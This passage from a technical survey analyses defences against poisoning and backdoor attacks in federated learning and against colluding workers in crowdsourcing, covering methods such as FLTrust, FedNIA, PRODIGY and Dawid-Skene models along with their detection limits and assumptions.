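| Attackers among 10 clients | IID: attackers missed | IID: honest clients flagged | Non-IID: attackers missed | Non-IID: honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 of 150 | – | 1 of 150 |
| 1 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 135 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 135 |
| 2 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 120 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 120 |
| 3 | 0 of 45 | 2 of 105 | 1 of 45 | 2 of 105 |
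| 4 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 90 |

These results are very good, including those with one attacker and with none. By contrast, a detector with a learned baseline, from *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, flagged about 40% of the honest clients in the same runs without attackers. Its threshold is the average anomaly score, so there are always some clients above it.

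The new detector also made almost no mistakes against three other attacks. For label flipping on non-IID digits, Zhang, Xue and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.5%, meaning one honest client was wrongly flagged in one of five runs. Another attack kept its weight updates close to honest ones, which is a weak test because the detector examines outputs. They argue, without testing it, that an attacker who imitated honest outputs would lose the backdoor. This is far from obvious, because the server's test images do not contain the trigger.

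### Activations produced by random noise

*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) avoids the need for clean data by feeding the models random noise. In every round, the server generates 100 noise inputs, runs each client's model on them and averages each neuron's activation over those inputs. It does the same with the current shared model and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the result. The autoencoder should reconstruct a client's activations well only if they resemble the shared model's. The server excludes clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the clients' average.

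Hallaji and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, which would allow 24 attackers among 50 clients. But their threshold cannot flag nearly that many. Suppose that a share p of the clients have the same error e and the others have none. The average is then pe and the standard deviation is e√(p(1 − p)), so e is above the threshold only if

e > pe + 2e√(p(1 − p)),

which requires p < 1/5. Cantelli's inequality implies the same limit for any other set of errors. With 50 clients, the server can therefore flag at most nine per round.

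The experiments used one to ten malicious clients among 50. With ten, the detection rate in a round cannot exceed 90%, even if the autoencoder perfectly separates malicious clients from honest ones. If all ten have the same error and the honest clients have none, the server flags nobody, because the attackers' error exactly equals the threshold. Real errors vary, so the server may catch different attackers in different rounds, and removing some of them may be enough to protect the model.

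The same calculation helps to explain a test in which Hallaji and colleagues varied the threshold. With the threshold at three standard deviations, the server can flag at most four of 50 clients, and in their test it missed many more attackers. At one standard deviation, it missed fewer attackers but flagged more honest clients. They chose two standard deviations as a compromise. They present the error rates only as a graph.

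A threshold of this kind also flags honest clients when there is no attack. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of honest clients exceed it each round. In a test with 100 honest clients, accuracy rose more slowly at first but eventually matched that of plain averaging.

FedNIA kept accuracy more stable than the other defences tested as the number of attackers grew. The tests covered corrupted images, flipped labels and backdoors on three image datasets. The backdoor results at the lowest attacker share provide little evidence about detection, because a single attacker had hardly any effect even on plain averaging. Hallaji and colleagues also tested attackers that adapt without knowing the server's defence, but left stronger adaptive attacks and extreme data imbalance to future work.

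### Combining closeness and variety

Colluding attackers can send nearly identical updates to defeat a defence that treats similar updates as trustworthy. FoolsGold would catch them, but it gives little protection against an attacker acting alone. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) combines the two approaches by giving each client one score for closeness and another for variety.

With ten clients, three of them malicious, the server scores each client for closeness and variety. For closeness, it ranks the other nine by their distance from the client. It ignores the two nearest, which might be accomplices, and the three farthest, which might be attackers. The score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared distances to the remaining four. For variety, the server takes the client and its two nearest neighbours and divides the standard deviation of their updates by the length of their average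 update. If the three attackers send identical updates, their variety score is zero.

The server multiplies the two scores and excludes the three clients with the lowest products. It averages the other updates, giving more weight to higher scores. If a client with unusual data moves twice as far from the others, its closeness score falls to about a quarter, but its variety score roughly doubles. The product falls only by half, so honest outliers get some protection.

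The rule assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the exact number of malicious clients is known to the server. In practice, it excludes an assumed number of clients, f-hat, whether or not they are attackers. If all ten clients are honest and f-hat = 3, it would exclude three of them, a false positive rate of 30%. If f-hat is correct, the server excludes one honest client for every attacker it misses.

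The formula also fails if f-hat is 1, because the group used to measure variety then contains only the client itself. Every client's score is zero, so the weighted average is undefined. A server using the rule as written would have to assume at least two attackers.

Ergisi and colleagues tested 10 to 100 clients, with malicious shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. The attackers know the defence and can see the honest updates. The researchers report that their method preserved a useful model in some settings where established robust rules failed, and that in other settings its worst results were better than those of the other rules. These results are about tolerance, and a good final model does not show that the method excluded the right three clients.

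### Assumed, proved and tested limits

Researchers usually create non-IID data by dividing each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter α, the less even the division. A client gets less than a tenth of an equal share of a class in about 10% of cases for α = 0.9 and ten clients, about a quarter for α = 0.5 and 50 clients, and more than 60% for α = 0.1.

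| Method | Feature and decision | Assumed limit | Proved limit | Malicious shares tested | Data split | Detection rate; false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold (Fung and colleagues) | Similarity of updates; less weight for similar clients | At least two attackers, no maximum; an honest client for each class | Convergence if similarity between clients is bounded; no malicious share | 2% (1 of 51) to 99% (990 of 1,000) | One class per client to IID | Reports attack success instead |
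| Projection (Tolpegin and colleagues) | Last-layer weight changes over many rounds; visual inspection | None stated | None | 2% to 20% of 50 | IID | Plots only |
| Representational dissimilarity (Zhang, Xue and colleagues) | Distances between outputs; outlier factor | Below half (4 of 10) | Bounds on the outlier factor; no malicious share | 10% to 40% of 10, and no attackers | IID; α = 0.9 | IID: 100%; 1.4%. Non-IID: 99.4%; 1.6% |
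| FedNIA (Hallaji and colleagues) | Activations on noise; error above mean plus two standard deviations | Below half | None; the threshold can flag at most 9 of 50 | 2% to 20% of 50 | α = 0.5 | Graph only |
| PRODIGY (Ergisi and colleagues) | Closeness and variety of updates; lowest f scores excluded | Below half, with f known | None | 10% to 30% of 10 to 100 | α = 0.1; handwriting split by writer | Excludes f clients; results concern the final model |

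Only one of the five detectors has numerical detection and false positive rates, and it was tested on the mildest of the non-IID splits made with a Dirichlet distribution. For FedNIA and PRODIGY, the assumed limit on the malicious share is also well above the largest share tested.

### How uneven data lead to false positives

The ten-client example from the first section shows how the errors arise. Clients 8, 9 and 10 again relabel all their 1s as 7s, but the honest clients now hold different proportions of 1s. The gradient entry for the bias of the "1" neuron is still 0.10 minus the proportion of images labelled 1.

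| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images labelled "1" | 5% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 15% | 2% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient entry | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

First, the honest values spread out, from between −0.02 and 0.02 in the original example to between −0.35 and 0.08. Second, the attackers are no longer far from the honest group. Their value is still 0.10, but client 6, which has few 1s, is only 0.02 away. If client 6 had no 1s, its value would be the same as theirs.

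Third, k-means makes only one split, and it isolates the wrong client. The split that explains the most variance puts client 7 in one cluster and all the other clients, including the attackers, in the other. The centres are 0.39 apart, so the server treats the entry as indicative and counts client 7 as suspicious.

Removing client 7 would also strengthen the attack. If all clients have the same number of images, client 7 holds almost half of the correctly labelled 1s, so the remaining honest clients would have much less data to counteract the attackers. Requiring a client to look suspicious on many features may not prevent this removal, because a client with so many 1s has fewer images of other digits and is likely to be unusual on the neurons for those digits too.

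Detectors that look for outliers in other features face the same difficulty. The local outlier factor is high for an isolated client whether its data are rare or poisoned. Zhang, Xue and colleagues prove that an honest client's factor stays below 1.5 if the largest distance in the honest group, after some smoothing, is less than 1.5 times the smallest. Uneven data make this condition less likely to hold. FedNIA compares clients with the current shared model, so a client whose data change the model in an unusual direction would probably have a large reconstruction error.

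FoolsGold makes the opposite error, penalising honest clients that resemble others. Client 7 would be fairly safe because no other client resembles it. But two honest clients with nearly the same unusual data, such as two hospitals that treat the same rare disease, could look like sybils. In a test with network traffic data, the server penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with a lone attacker. FoolsGold normally discounts a client's similarity to another client that has a closer match elsewhere. Without this discount, errors on the targeted class increased in an attack on the same data, although the attackers had almost no success with or without it.

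### Experiments that vary the data split

Isolating the effect of uneven data requires changing the split with the malicious share fixed. Fung and colleagues did this most thoroughly, using five sybils and ten honest clients, a malicious share of 33%. They varied each group's data separately in five steps, from one class per client to an even mixture of all classes. FoolsGold kept the attack success rate below 1% in all 25 combinations, on both handwritten digits and faces.

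Fung and colleagues explain the result for even mixtures by noting that the random choice of training examples makes honest clients' updates differ even when their data are similar, whereas the sybils' poisoned labels give their updates a distinct common direction. The experiment measured attack success, so it doesn't show how much weight individual honest clients lost.

They also found that Multi-Krum performed especially poorly on non-IID data, even though they gave it the exact number of sybils. Multi-Krum removes the updates that are farthest from their neighbours. When honest clients hold different classes and the sybils all hold the same one, the sybils' updates are close together and the honest clients' updates are far apart, so it removes the honest ones.

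Representational dissimilarity analysis flagged seven honest clients in the IID runs and eight in the non-IID runs, out of 600 in each case. The only attacker it missed was in a non-IID run. These counts are no evidence of a difference between the two splits, but the non-IID data were only mildly uneven, and a split with α = 0.1 could give very different results.

In the same experiments, the detector with the learned baseline did worse on non-IID data for one text dataset, Yahoo Answers questions. Its false positive rate rose from 10% on IID data to 35% on non-IID data, and the share of attackers it missed rose from 0% to 15%. On digits, neither figure changed much, whereas Auror lost nearly all of its benefit on non-IID digits. The effect of a split therefore depends on the task and the feature as well as on α, so it is unwise to predict one detector's errors from another's.

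Removing clients can lower accuracy on uneven (non-IID) data even if detection is good. Zhang, Xue and colleagues tested a backdoor that used an apple logo on images of clothing. On IID data, the model reached 86.4% accuracy with their defence and 86.8% with plain averaging. On non-IID data, the figures were 81.7% and 86.7%, although the defence reduced the attack success rate from 50.7% to 0.2%. They don't explain the loss, but a likely reason is that the malicious clients also held many correctly labelled images. When all clients have similar data, the remaining clients can make up for the lost images, but when the data is uneven, they may lack some of the information those images contained.

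### Why the headline percentages are not comparable

The 97.6% detection accuracy that Zhang, Xue and colleagues report is an average F1 score, and the actual detection rate was higher. F1 also depends on the number of attackers. If a detector finds every attacker and wrongly flags one honest client, its F1 score is 0.67 with one attacker and 0.89 with four. Two detectors that make the same mistakes can therefore have different average scores if one was tested at more low attacker shares.

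A low attack success rate is even harder to interpret, since the attack may have been too weak to succeed even without a defence. One malicious client in 50 did almost no damage in the experiments by Hallaji and colleagues and by Tolpegin and colleagues, but a single attacker did serious damage in the digit experiment by Fung and colleagues.

The number of clients also matters, because a malicious share of 10% is one attacker among ten clients but ten among 100. FoolsGold can recognise the group of ten but not the lone attacker. The share matters most for FedNIA's threshold. For Tolpegin and colleagues' plots, the number of rounds in which each attacker takes part may matter more than the share or the number of clients.

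The tests also differed in how conspicuous the attackers were. In the image backdoor tests of representational dissimilarity analysis, attackers trained for twice as long as honest clients, which strengthens the attack but may also make their models easier to recognise. In FedNIA's tests of corrupted images and label flipping, attackers poisoned all the examples they could. The Auror experiments showed that attackers who poison only part of their data can be much harder to detect.

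Researchers often choose settings using the same kinds of attack that they use for the final results, which an operator facing an unknown attack cannot do. Hallaji and colleagues compared missed attackers and false alarms at three thresholds and used the best compromise throughout. Zhang, Xue and colleagues chose their threshold of 1.5 based on experimental experience. The same starting value worked on all five datasets, which is reassuring. However, every attack in their paper involved a planted trigger or changed labels, and none of the attackers adapted to the detector.

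The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. The largest text model in these experiments was an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. Hallaji and colleagues expect that FedNIA could be applied to transformers, the networks behind current language models, but did not test this. Fine-tuning a language model often changes only a small set of added weights, so the same features may not separate honest clients from malicious ones.

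The best evidence that a defence can detect a single attacker comes from 30 runs in which representational dissimilarity analysis found the lone attacker every time. Even if the runs were independent, a detector that missed one attacker in ten would have a 4% chance of finding all 30. Each attacker was also one of only ten clients, so the runs do not show whether the method would find one attacker among hundreds.

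There is even less evidence near the upper limit. Apart from FoolsGold, which relies on a different assumption, no method in the table was tested with a malicious share above 40%. With ten clients, 40% is the highest share below half. Testing a detector closer to the limit requires more clients, for example 24 attackers among 50, and a threshold that can flag that many.

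## Methods that use trusted data to work past half

A server with some clean data of its own can, in principle, cope with any share of malicious clients. In the two-scenario proof, the server could not tell whether the honest clients were the five pulling the parameter θ towards 0 or the five pulling it towards 10. Suppose the server has 25 examples known to be genuine, each of which gives an estimate of θ with a standard deviation of 5. The average of these estimates is then accurate to about 1. If the average is 0.7, the group at 10 is malicious, and this would be just as clear if that group had nine members instead of five.

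The server still needs the honest clients, because it can estimate θ far more precisely from their thousands of examples than from its own 25. It needs the trusted data only to decide which group to believe. A client run by the operator, an early period without attackers or, in crowdsourcing, questions with known answers can serve the same purpose.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, built a defence on this idea that later work still uses as a reference point. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root set, which by default has 100 examples. In each round:

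1. The server trains the current model on the root set, as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀.
2. For each client's update gᵢ, it computes the cosine similarity cᵢ with g₀. The client's trust score is cᵢ if this is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending large numbers.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

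Every update with a positive score points at least partly in the direction of g₀, so the weighted average does too. The server never compares clients with each other, so the rule does not require a majority of them to be honest.

Attackers can still push the model sideways. If a malicious update is at an angle φ to g₀, its weight is cos φ and its sideways part is sin φ. Its sideways push is the product of the two, which is greatest at 45°. Suppose 60 of 100 clients send updates at 45° in the same sideways direction, while the 40 honest clients have trust scores of 0.5 and their sideways parts cancel out. The model then moves forward by 0.64 times the length of g₀ and sideways by 0.48 times that length. If the sideways movement increases the error on the root set, the server's next update will point back against it, but if that error doesn't change, nothing corrects the movement.

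Cao and colleagues ran most of their tests with 20% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the worst untargeted attack raised the error rate of plain averaging from 16% to 90% and that of the median from 25% to 82%. FLTrust's error rate rose only from 18% to 20%, even when an attacker who knew every client's update and the direction of g₀ optimised the attack against it. On non-IID digits, a model trained only on the root set had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

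They then raised the malicious share as far as 95%. Under the optimised attack, FLTrust remained about as accurate as plain averaging without attackers at these shares:

- over 60% on IID digits
- up to 60% on clothing images and CIFAR-10
- over 40% on non-IID digits and on medical images
- up to 40% on activity data from smartphones.

The researchers also give a figure of 90% for non-IID digits, so the limit there is unclear. For the smartphone data, the reported range ends below half. These data are the most realistic case because each of the 30 clients is a real user, whereas the researchers divided the other datasets artificially.

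FLTrust also kept the success rate of a backdoor attack close to zero on non-IID digits with up to 95% malicious clients. But the tests did not include a backdoor designed to get past the trust score. The backdoor tested relied on greatly enlarged updates, which the rescaling step neutralises, and the optimised attack was untargeted.

FLTrust tolerates malicious participants better than it detects them. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports that FLTrust's detection accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.88 under various attacks when the researchers added no noise.

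### Small and unrepresentative root sets

Cao and colleagues tested root sets of 50 to 500 examples on non-IID digits. A hundred examples were enough to stop the attacks, and larger sets improved the results only slightly.

The composition of the root set mattered much more. The researchers drew a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class and the rest evenly from the other nine. The table gives error rates with 20% malicious clients under the optimised attack, except in the last row.

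| Share of the root set from one class | 10% (balanced) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID digits | 6% | 7% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| Clothing images | 14% | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error rate of 90%. When one class makes up 60% of the root set, the set still contains four or five examples of each other class, yet the defence has already failed on clothing images. The median, which needs no trusted data, had an error rate of at most 27% on these images under all the attacks tested. A badly chosen root set can therefore be worse than none, even when a large majority of clients are honest. *XFED* (2026) also found, on another dataset, that a more biased root set lowered FLTrust's accuracy without attackers and made it more vulnerable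 to attack.

A balanced root set is sometimes easy to obtain. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a provider trains a model on clean images before letting clients fine-tune its last part, so the provider can keep some of those images as the root set for FLTrust. The paper uses 100 images per class, or 1,000 in total.

Cao and colleagues also prove that FLTrust's final error is bounded for any number of malicious clients. They assume a strongly convex loss, a single local training step, and a root set from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound is proportional to

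√(d/|D₀|),

apart from a small extra term, where d is the number of weights in the model and |D₀| is the size of the root set. Neither the number of clients nor the malicious share appears in it, so the theorem promises nothing more when most clients are honest. For the smartphone model, which has about 3,400 weights, and 100 root examples, the square root is about 6, and the theorem multiplies it by further constants. A root set four times as large would halve the bound. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem that 100 examples can be enough.

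### A successor tested at 90% malicious clients

In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report that their method outperforms existing defences on three strongly non-IID image datasets, with 90% malicious clients and seven kinds of attack in every round. They say FLTrust works with up to about 60% malicious clients.

The server sends a small set of clean examples to every client, which must copy them several times and train on them along with its own data. A model trained this way should be very confident about these examples, and poisoning should reduce that confidence. The server measures how far each client's predictions on the examples are from those of a clean reference model, then uses a classifier to decide whether the client is malicious. It trained this classifier beforehand on its own models, some clean and some poisoned with known attacks.

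Since the server judges each client separately, a malicious majority has no direct advantage. However, the attackers have the clean test examples, so a malicious client could train faithfully on them and poison only the rest of its data, for example with a trigger that none of the clean examples contains. Its predictions on the clean examples might then look normal. Jiang and colleagues allow attackers to see honest clients' models, but high accuracy against seven existing attacks is weak evidence that the defence would detect an attacker who deliberately tries to pass this test. The 90% claim is best read as applying to attacks that disturb the model's predictions on clean examples.

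### Detectors that learn what normal updates look like

Other detectors use clean data to learn what normal updates look like. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li and colleagues train a variational autoencoder (a variant of the network in FedNIA) on a random selection of the model's weights. In each round, the server excludes every client whose reconstruction error is above the average.

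The examples of normal weights come from training the same model centrally on the benchmark's test data. For MNIST, the server therefore has 10,000 labelled images from the same source as the clients' images, a hundred times as many as in FLTrust's root set. Such a server could train a good digit classifier without any clients. Li and colleagues argue that a public dataset is usually available in practice, but it is a much stronger assumption that the dataset matches the clients' data this closely.

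The tests used 20, 30 or 50 attackers among 100 clients. The detector's F1 scores were at least 0.97 when attackers added noise or reversed the signs of their updates, and between 0.87 and 1.00 for backdoor attacks. With 30 attackers, a score of 0.87 could mean missing seven attackers or wrongly flagging nine honest clients. With 50 attackers, the model was still more accurate than with two robust aggregation rules, so the trusted data helped when exactly half the clients were attackers.

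The threshold makes the defence depend on the other clients again. Suppose 70 honest clients have an error of 1 and 29 attackers have an error of 3. The threshold is the average error, about 1.6, which separates the two groups. If one more attacker sends an update with an error of 1,000, the average rises to 11.6, and the server excludes only that client. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot learn the threshold in advance because the server sets it after receiving all updates, but this attack doesn't require knowing it. A threshold based on clean data alone would prevent the attack. It might also avoid many of the false positives that a later comparison found when nobody was attacking.

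Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) claim that *GShield* needs neither clean auxiliary data nor prior knowledge of the attackers. The server instead learns from the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, which they call safe rounds and assume to be free of attackers. In each of these rounds, it compares the clients' last-layer gradients, divides the clients into two clusters with k-means and keeps the larger, denser one. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within that cluster. In later rounds, it excludes any client whose similarity score is too many standard deviations from the recorded mean.

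Requiring an attack-free period is equivalent to requiring clean data. In the experiments, malicious clients appeared only after the safe rounds, which took up to 30% of the training on images. If attackers were a majority during those rounds, they could form the larger cluster, and the server would learn their behaviour as normal.

Even a clean start may not help against a later malicious majority, because the server keeps only the usual level of similarity, not the direction of honest updates. The published algorithm appears to score clients by their similarity to others in the same round. Suppose the usual level is 0.8 and seven of ten clients later become malicious. If similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0 between them, a malicious client's average similarity to the other nine is 0.53 and an honest client's is 0.18, so the malicious clients are closer to the usual level. With five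 clients in each group, all ten scores are equal, so the symmetry of the two-scenario argument remains.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested the method with only 5% to 25% of clients malicious, and it did well in that range. On one set of network-traffic data, with 25% malicious clients and five attack-free rounds, the model recognised 77% of the examples in the class under attack, compared with at most 0.2% for four other defences. On handwritten digits, the figures were 98% for the method and 85% to 87% for the others. Part of the advantage comes from the attack-free rounds, because the other defences did not learn a baseline from them. More attack-free rounds did not always help, and using 15 instead of five lowered the method's figure for the network traffic from 77% to 62%.

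A third detector has a better basis for claiming to work regardless of the number of attackers. Raza, Li and colleagues present it in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022), where they criticise earlier methods for working only when attackers are few or their number is known. Their server trains a reference model on a public dataset and records its internal activations. A second model learns the normal range of these activations. The server then runs each client's model on public test examples and rejects the client if too many of the activations fall outside that range.

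The threshold comes entirely from the public data, so the verdict on one client does not depend on how many others are malicious. But Raza and colleagues assume that the dataset covers every class and that attackers cannot alter it, which they admit may look like a very strong assumption. An honest hospital whose patients differ from those in the public data could also look malicious, even if there were no attackers.

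### A short list of possible models

A server facing a malicious majority can still narrow down the possible models without trusted data. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns several candidate models, at least one of which is guaranteed to be good.

Suppose two of ten clients are honest and pull θ towards 0, while the eight attackers form pairs that pull it towards 10, 20, 30 and 40. The server cannot tell which pair is honest, but it can return the list 0, 10, 20, 30, 40. The attackers cannot make the list much longer, because each candidate needs support from about as many clients as there are honest ones. If all eight attackers supported a single false value instead, the list would still include the honest pair's value.

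The theorem is stated for data points, and here each client counts as one point. Let h be the honest share, which is 1 − f/n. For strongly convex losses, the list has at most

1/((1 − c)h)

candidates, rounded down, where c is a number up to ½ that the user chooses. The distance from the best candidate to the right model is at most of the order of

(σ/μ) · √(log(2/h)/(hc)),

where σ measures how much honest gradients vary and μ is the smallest curvature of the losses. If 20% of clients are honest, c = 0.1 gives at most five candidates and c = 0.5 at most ten. The longer list reduces the square root from 10.7 to 4.8, so the user can accept more candidates in return for a tighter guarantee. With 10% honest clients, the list has 10 to 20 candidates, depending on c.

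Choosing from the list takes little trusted data. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number of verified examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from five candidates to ten requires only a few more. The FLTrust theorem requires far more trusted data, because the root set has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. Choosing from the list needs less because the untrusted clients' data has already narrowed the options to a few candidates. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) also combines a few verified examples with much untrusted data, in this case from crowd workers who are mostly adversarial.

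The two kinds of guarantee are closely related. If k verified examples are enough to learn a model, a server with no verified examples could draw random groups of k examples from the untrusted data and train one model on each group. With 20% honest data and k = 3, about one group in 125 is entirely honest, so a few hundred candidate models would probably include a good one.

For neural networks, the list is mostly a theoretical result so far. Their losses are not convex, and Charikar and colleagues describe the bound from their main theorem as essentially vacuous even for a simple linear classifier. The honest data must also come from one distribution, and for estimating a mean the theorem requires at least d/h points, which is 5,000 clients for 1,000 parameters and 20% honest clients. The final model cannot be better than the best candidate on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable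 Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists, which left a large error even after trusted data was used to pick the best entry. The paper studies how to make the lists more accurate.

### What takes the place of the half limit

When the server has trusted data, attackers gain more from making claims those data cannot rule out than from outnumbering honest clients. In the example at the start of this section, the server's 25 examples give an estimate of θ with a standard error of about 1. A malicious majority fails if it claims θ = 10, but may well succeed if it claims θ = 2, which is only two standard errors from the truth. With 2,500 examples, the standard error is 0.1, and attackers would have to stay within about 0.2 of the truth. The size of the trusted dataset therefore limits the damage, much as variation among honest clients does when there is no trusted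 data.

More examples do not help if they are unrepresentative. If the trusted data come from users for whom the best θ is 3, a larger sample only brings the server's estimate closer to 3, which is the wrong value. Backdoors are an extreme case, because clean data normally contain no examples of the trigger. A malicious majority could agree with the server on every trusted example and still plant a backdoor. Poisoned trusted data are worse, since the server would then favour the attackers and reject honest clients. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk for root sets collected from the internet or exposed to an insider, and recommend that operators have employees create and label the examples.

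Keeping the trusted data secret matters more for some tests than for others. FLTrust withstood an untargeted attacker who knew the server's update, so hiding the root set was not essential there. Secrecy matters more when a client can pass by behaving well on particular examples, as in FedGuard. Keeping the examples on the server would make such a test harder to cheat, but FedGuard has to send them to every client because honest clients train on them.

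## Crowdsourced labels and ratings

In crowdsourcing, participants (workers) send answers instead of updates to the requester, the person or company that commissions the labels. The requester fills the server's role but has far fewer numbers to compare. A worker who labels 20 photographs contributes 20 values, whereas even a small network's update contains thousands. The usual features are how often a worker agrees with others, which errors the worker makes, and how often the worker gives each answer.

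Workers also answer different items, so many pairs of workers share few items. In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared aggregation methods on two real datasets. In one, 176 workers judged whether pairs of product descriptions matched, and each of the 8,315 pairs received three answers. The average worker answered about 141 items, so two workers would share only two or three if items were assigned evenly and at random. In the other, 85 workers judged the tone of 1,000 tweets, with 20 answers per tweet, so two workers would share about 55 under the same assumption.

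### The worker-accuracy model

Most research on the problem builds on a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. In its simplest version, the one-coin model, worker i has the same probability pᵢ of answering each item correctly, and workers make their errors independently. The full version lets a worker's accuracy depend on the true answer, so it can also describe a worker who overuses one label.

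For yes/no questions, it helps to define a worker's skill as sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. Skill is 1 for a perfect worker, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two workers then agree with probability

(1 + sᵢsⱼ)/2.

The requester can therefore estimate each worker's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, workers 1 and 3 on 66%, and workers 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their skills are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Worker 1's skill is √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, and the other two have accuracies of 80% and 70%. Reversing every worker's answers would leave the agreement rates unchanged, so the requester also has to assume that workers are better than chance on average.

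When the requester knows each worker's accuracy p, the best rule for yes/no questions is a vote in which each worker has the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). A worker with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.2, and a guesser has a weight of 0. A worker who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Under this model, spammers who guess independently do little harm once the requester has enough answers to identify them, and the answers of independent liars are even useful.

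Colluders violate the assumption of independence. In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) extend the agreement formula to cover them. If eᵢ and eⱼ are the two workers' error rates, they agree with probability

1 − eᵢ − eⱼ + 2eᵢeⱼ + 2cᵢⱼ,

where the covariance cᵢⱼ measures how far their errors fall on the same items. Two workers who are each wrong 40% of the time would agree on 52% of items if their errors were independent. If they copy each other, they agree on 100%, and c is 0.24. A requester who assumes that c is zero would take this as a sign of two perfect workers.

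### Five honest workers and four colluders

Suppose the correct answer to an item is "yes". Five honest workers are each right 80% of the time, and four colluders all answer "no". A majority vote gives the correct answer only if all five honest workers are right, which happens 33% of the time. If the four guessed independently instead, the vote would be correct 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the honest workers alone.

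Estimating skills does not necessarily help. If the colluders lie on every item, each has a skill of −1, which fits the one-coin model. The nine workers' average accuracy is then only 44%, so a requester who assumes that the average worker beats chance would choose the reversed solution and trust the colluders. If honest workers are 80% accurate, the average falls below 50% once liars make up more than 37.5% of workers.

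Colluders can do better by lying selectively. Suppose all four colluders answered an item but only two honest workers did. The colluders are 44% of the workers but 67% of those who answered this item, so they win by four votes to two even if both honest workers are right. If they lie only on such items and answer all others correctly, their answers will nearly always match the majority, so their estimated accuracy will be close to 100%. The two honest workers will lose credit for their correct answers. A vote weighted by estimated accuracy would then favour the colluders even more.

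Such local majorities also arise by chance. The table shows the percentage of items on which malicious workers form a majority if the requester assigns items at random from a large pool. Its two columns use the numbers of answers per item in the product and tweet datasets.

| Malicious share of workers | 3 answers per item | 20 answers per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
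| 30% | 21.6% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 12.8% |

### A guarantee that needs an honest majority

Kleindessner and Awasthi allow malicious workers to lie on any items and coordinate perfectly, but they require at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers to follow the one-coin model and be right more than half of the time. With 30 workers, at least 17 must be honest, so at most 13 can be malicious. In the example, five of the nine workers are honest, which is too few because at least six are needed.

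Their method searches for error rates and covariances that explain all the agreement rates and leave at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers with zero covariance with everyone else. Only one solution can meet this condition. Among 30 workers, for example, any two groups of 17 share at least four members, and three shared members are enough to determine everyone's accuracy, as in the three-worker calculation above. If exactly half of the workers are honest, two groups of that size may not overlap at all, and Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which either half could be the honest one.

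Kleindessner and Awasthi require no fixed number of ratings per worker, because their guarantee depends on how many items each pair of workers has in common. With 30 workers, their bound requires about 520 shared items per pair to estimate all agreement rates to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The guaranteed error in the workers' estimated accuracies shrinks only with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, so halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many shared items. Neither of the two datasets above has nearly that many shared items per pair. The bound is probably pessimistic, and in their own experiments on real data they set the minimum for a pair at ten or three shared items.

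Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, study the case in which most pairs of workers have no items in common. They make a separate estimate of a worker's skill from that worker's agreement with each co-worker who answered some of the same items. They then discard the F highest and F lowest estimates and average the rest, much like a trimmed mean. The guarantee requires that no worker shares items with more than F malicious co-workers, and that the network linking workers who share items is well connected. It therefore depends on the malicious workers' positions in the network as well as their number.

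If the requester creates this network at random and keeps it sparse, so that workers have few items in common, Ma and Olshevsky prove that their method tolerates a malicious share just below 1/(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of workers. The formula gives 26% for 1,000 workers and 16% for ten billion, both well below half, although the proof concerns very large n.

### A guarantee for an honest minority

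*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers the case in which most workers are malicious. The requester rates some items personally, and these ratings serve the same purpose as the trusted data in the previous section.

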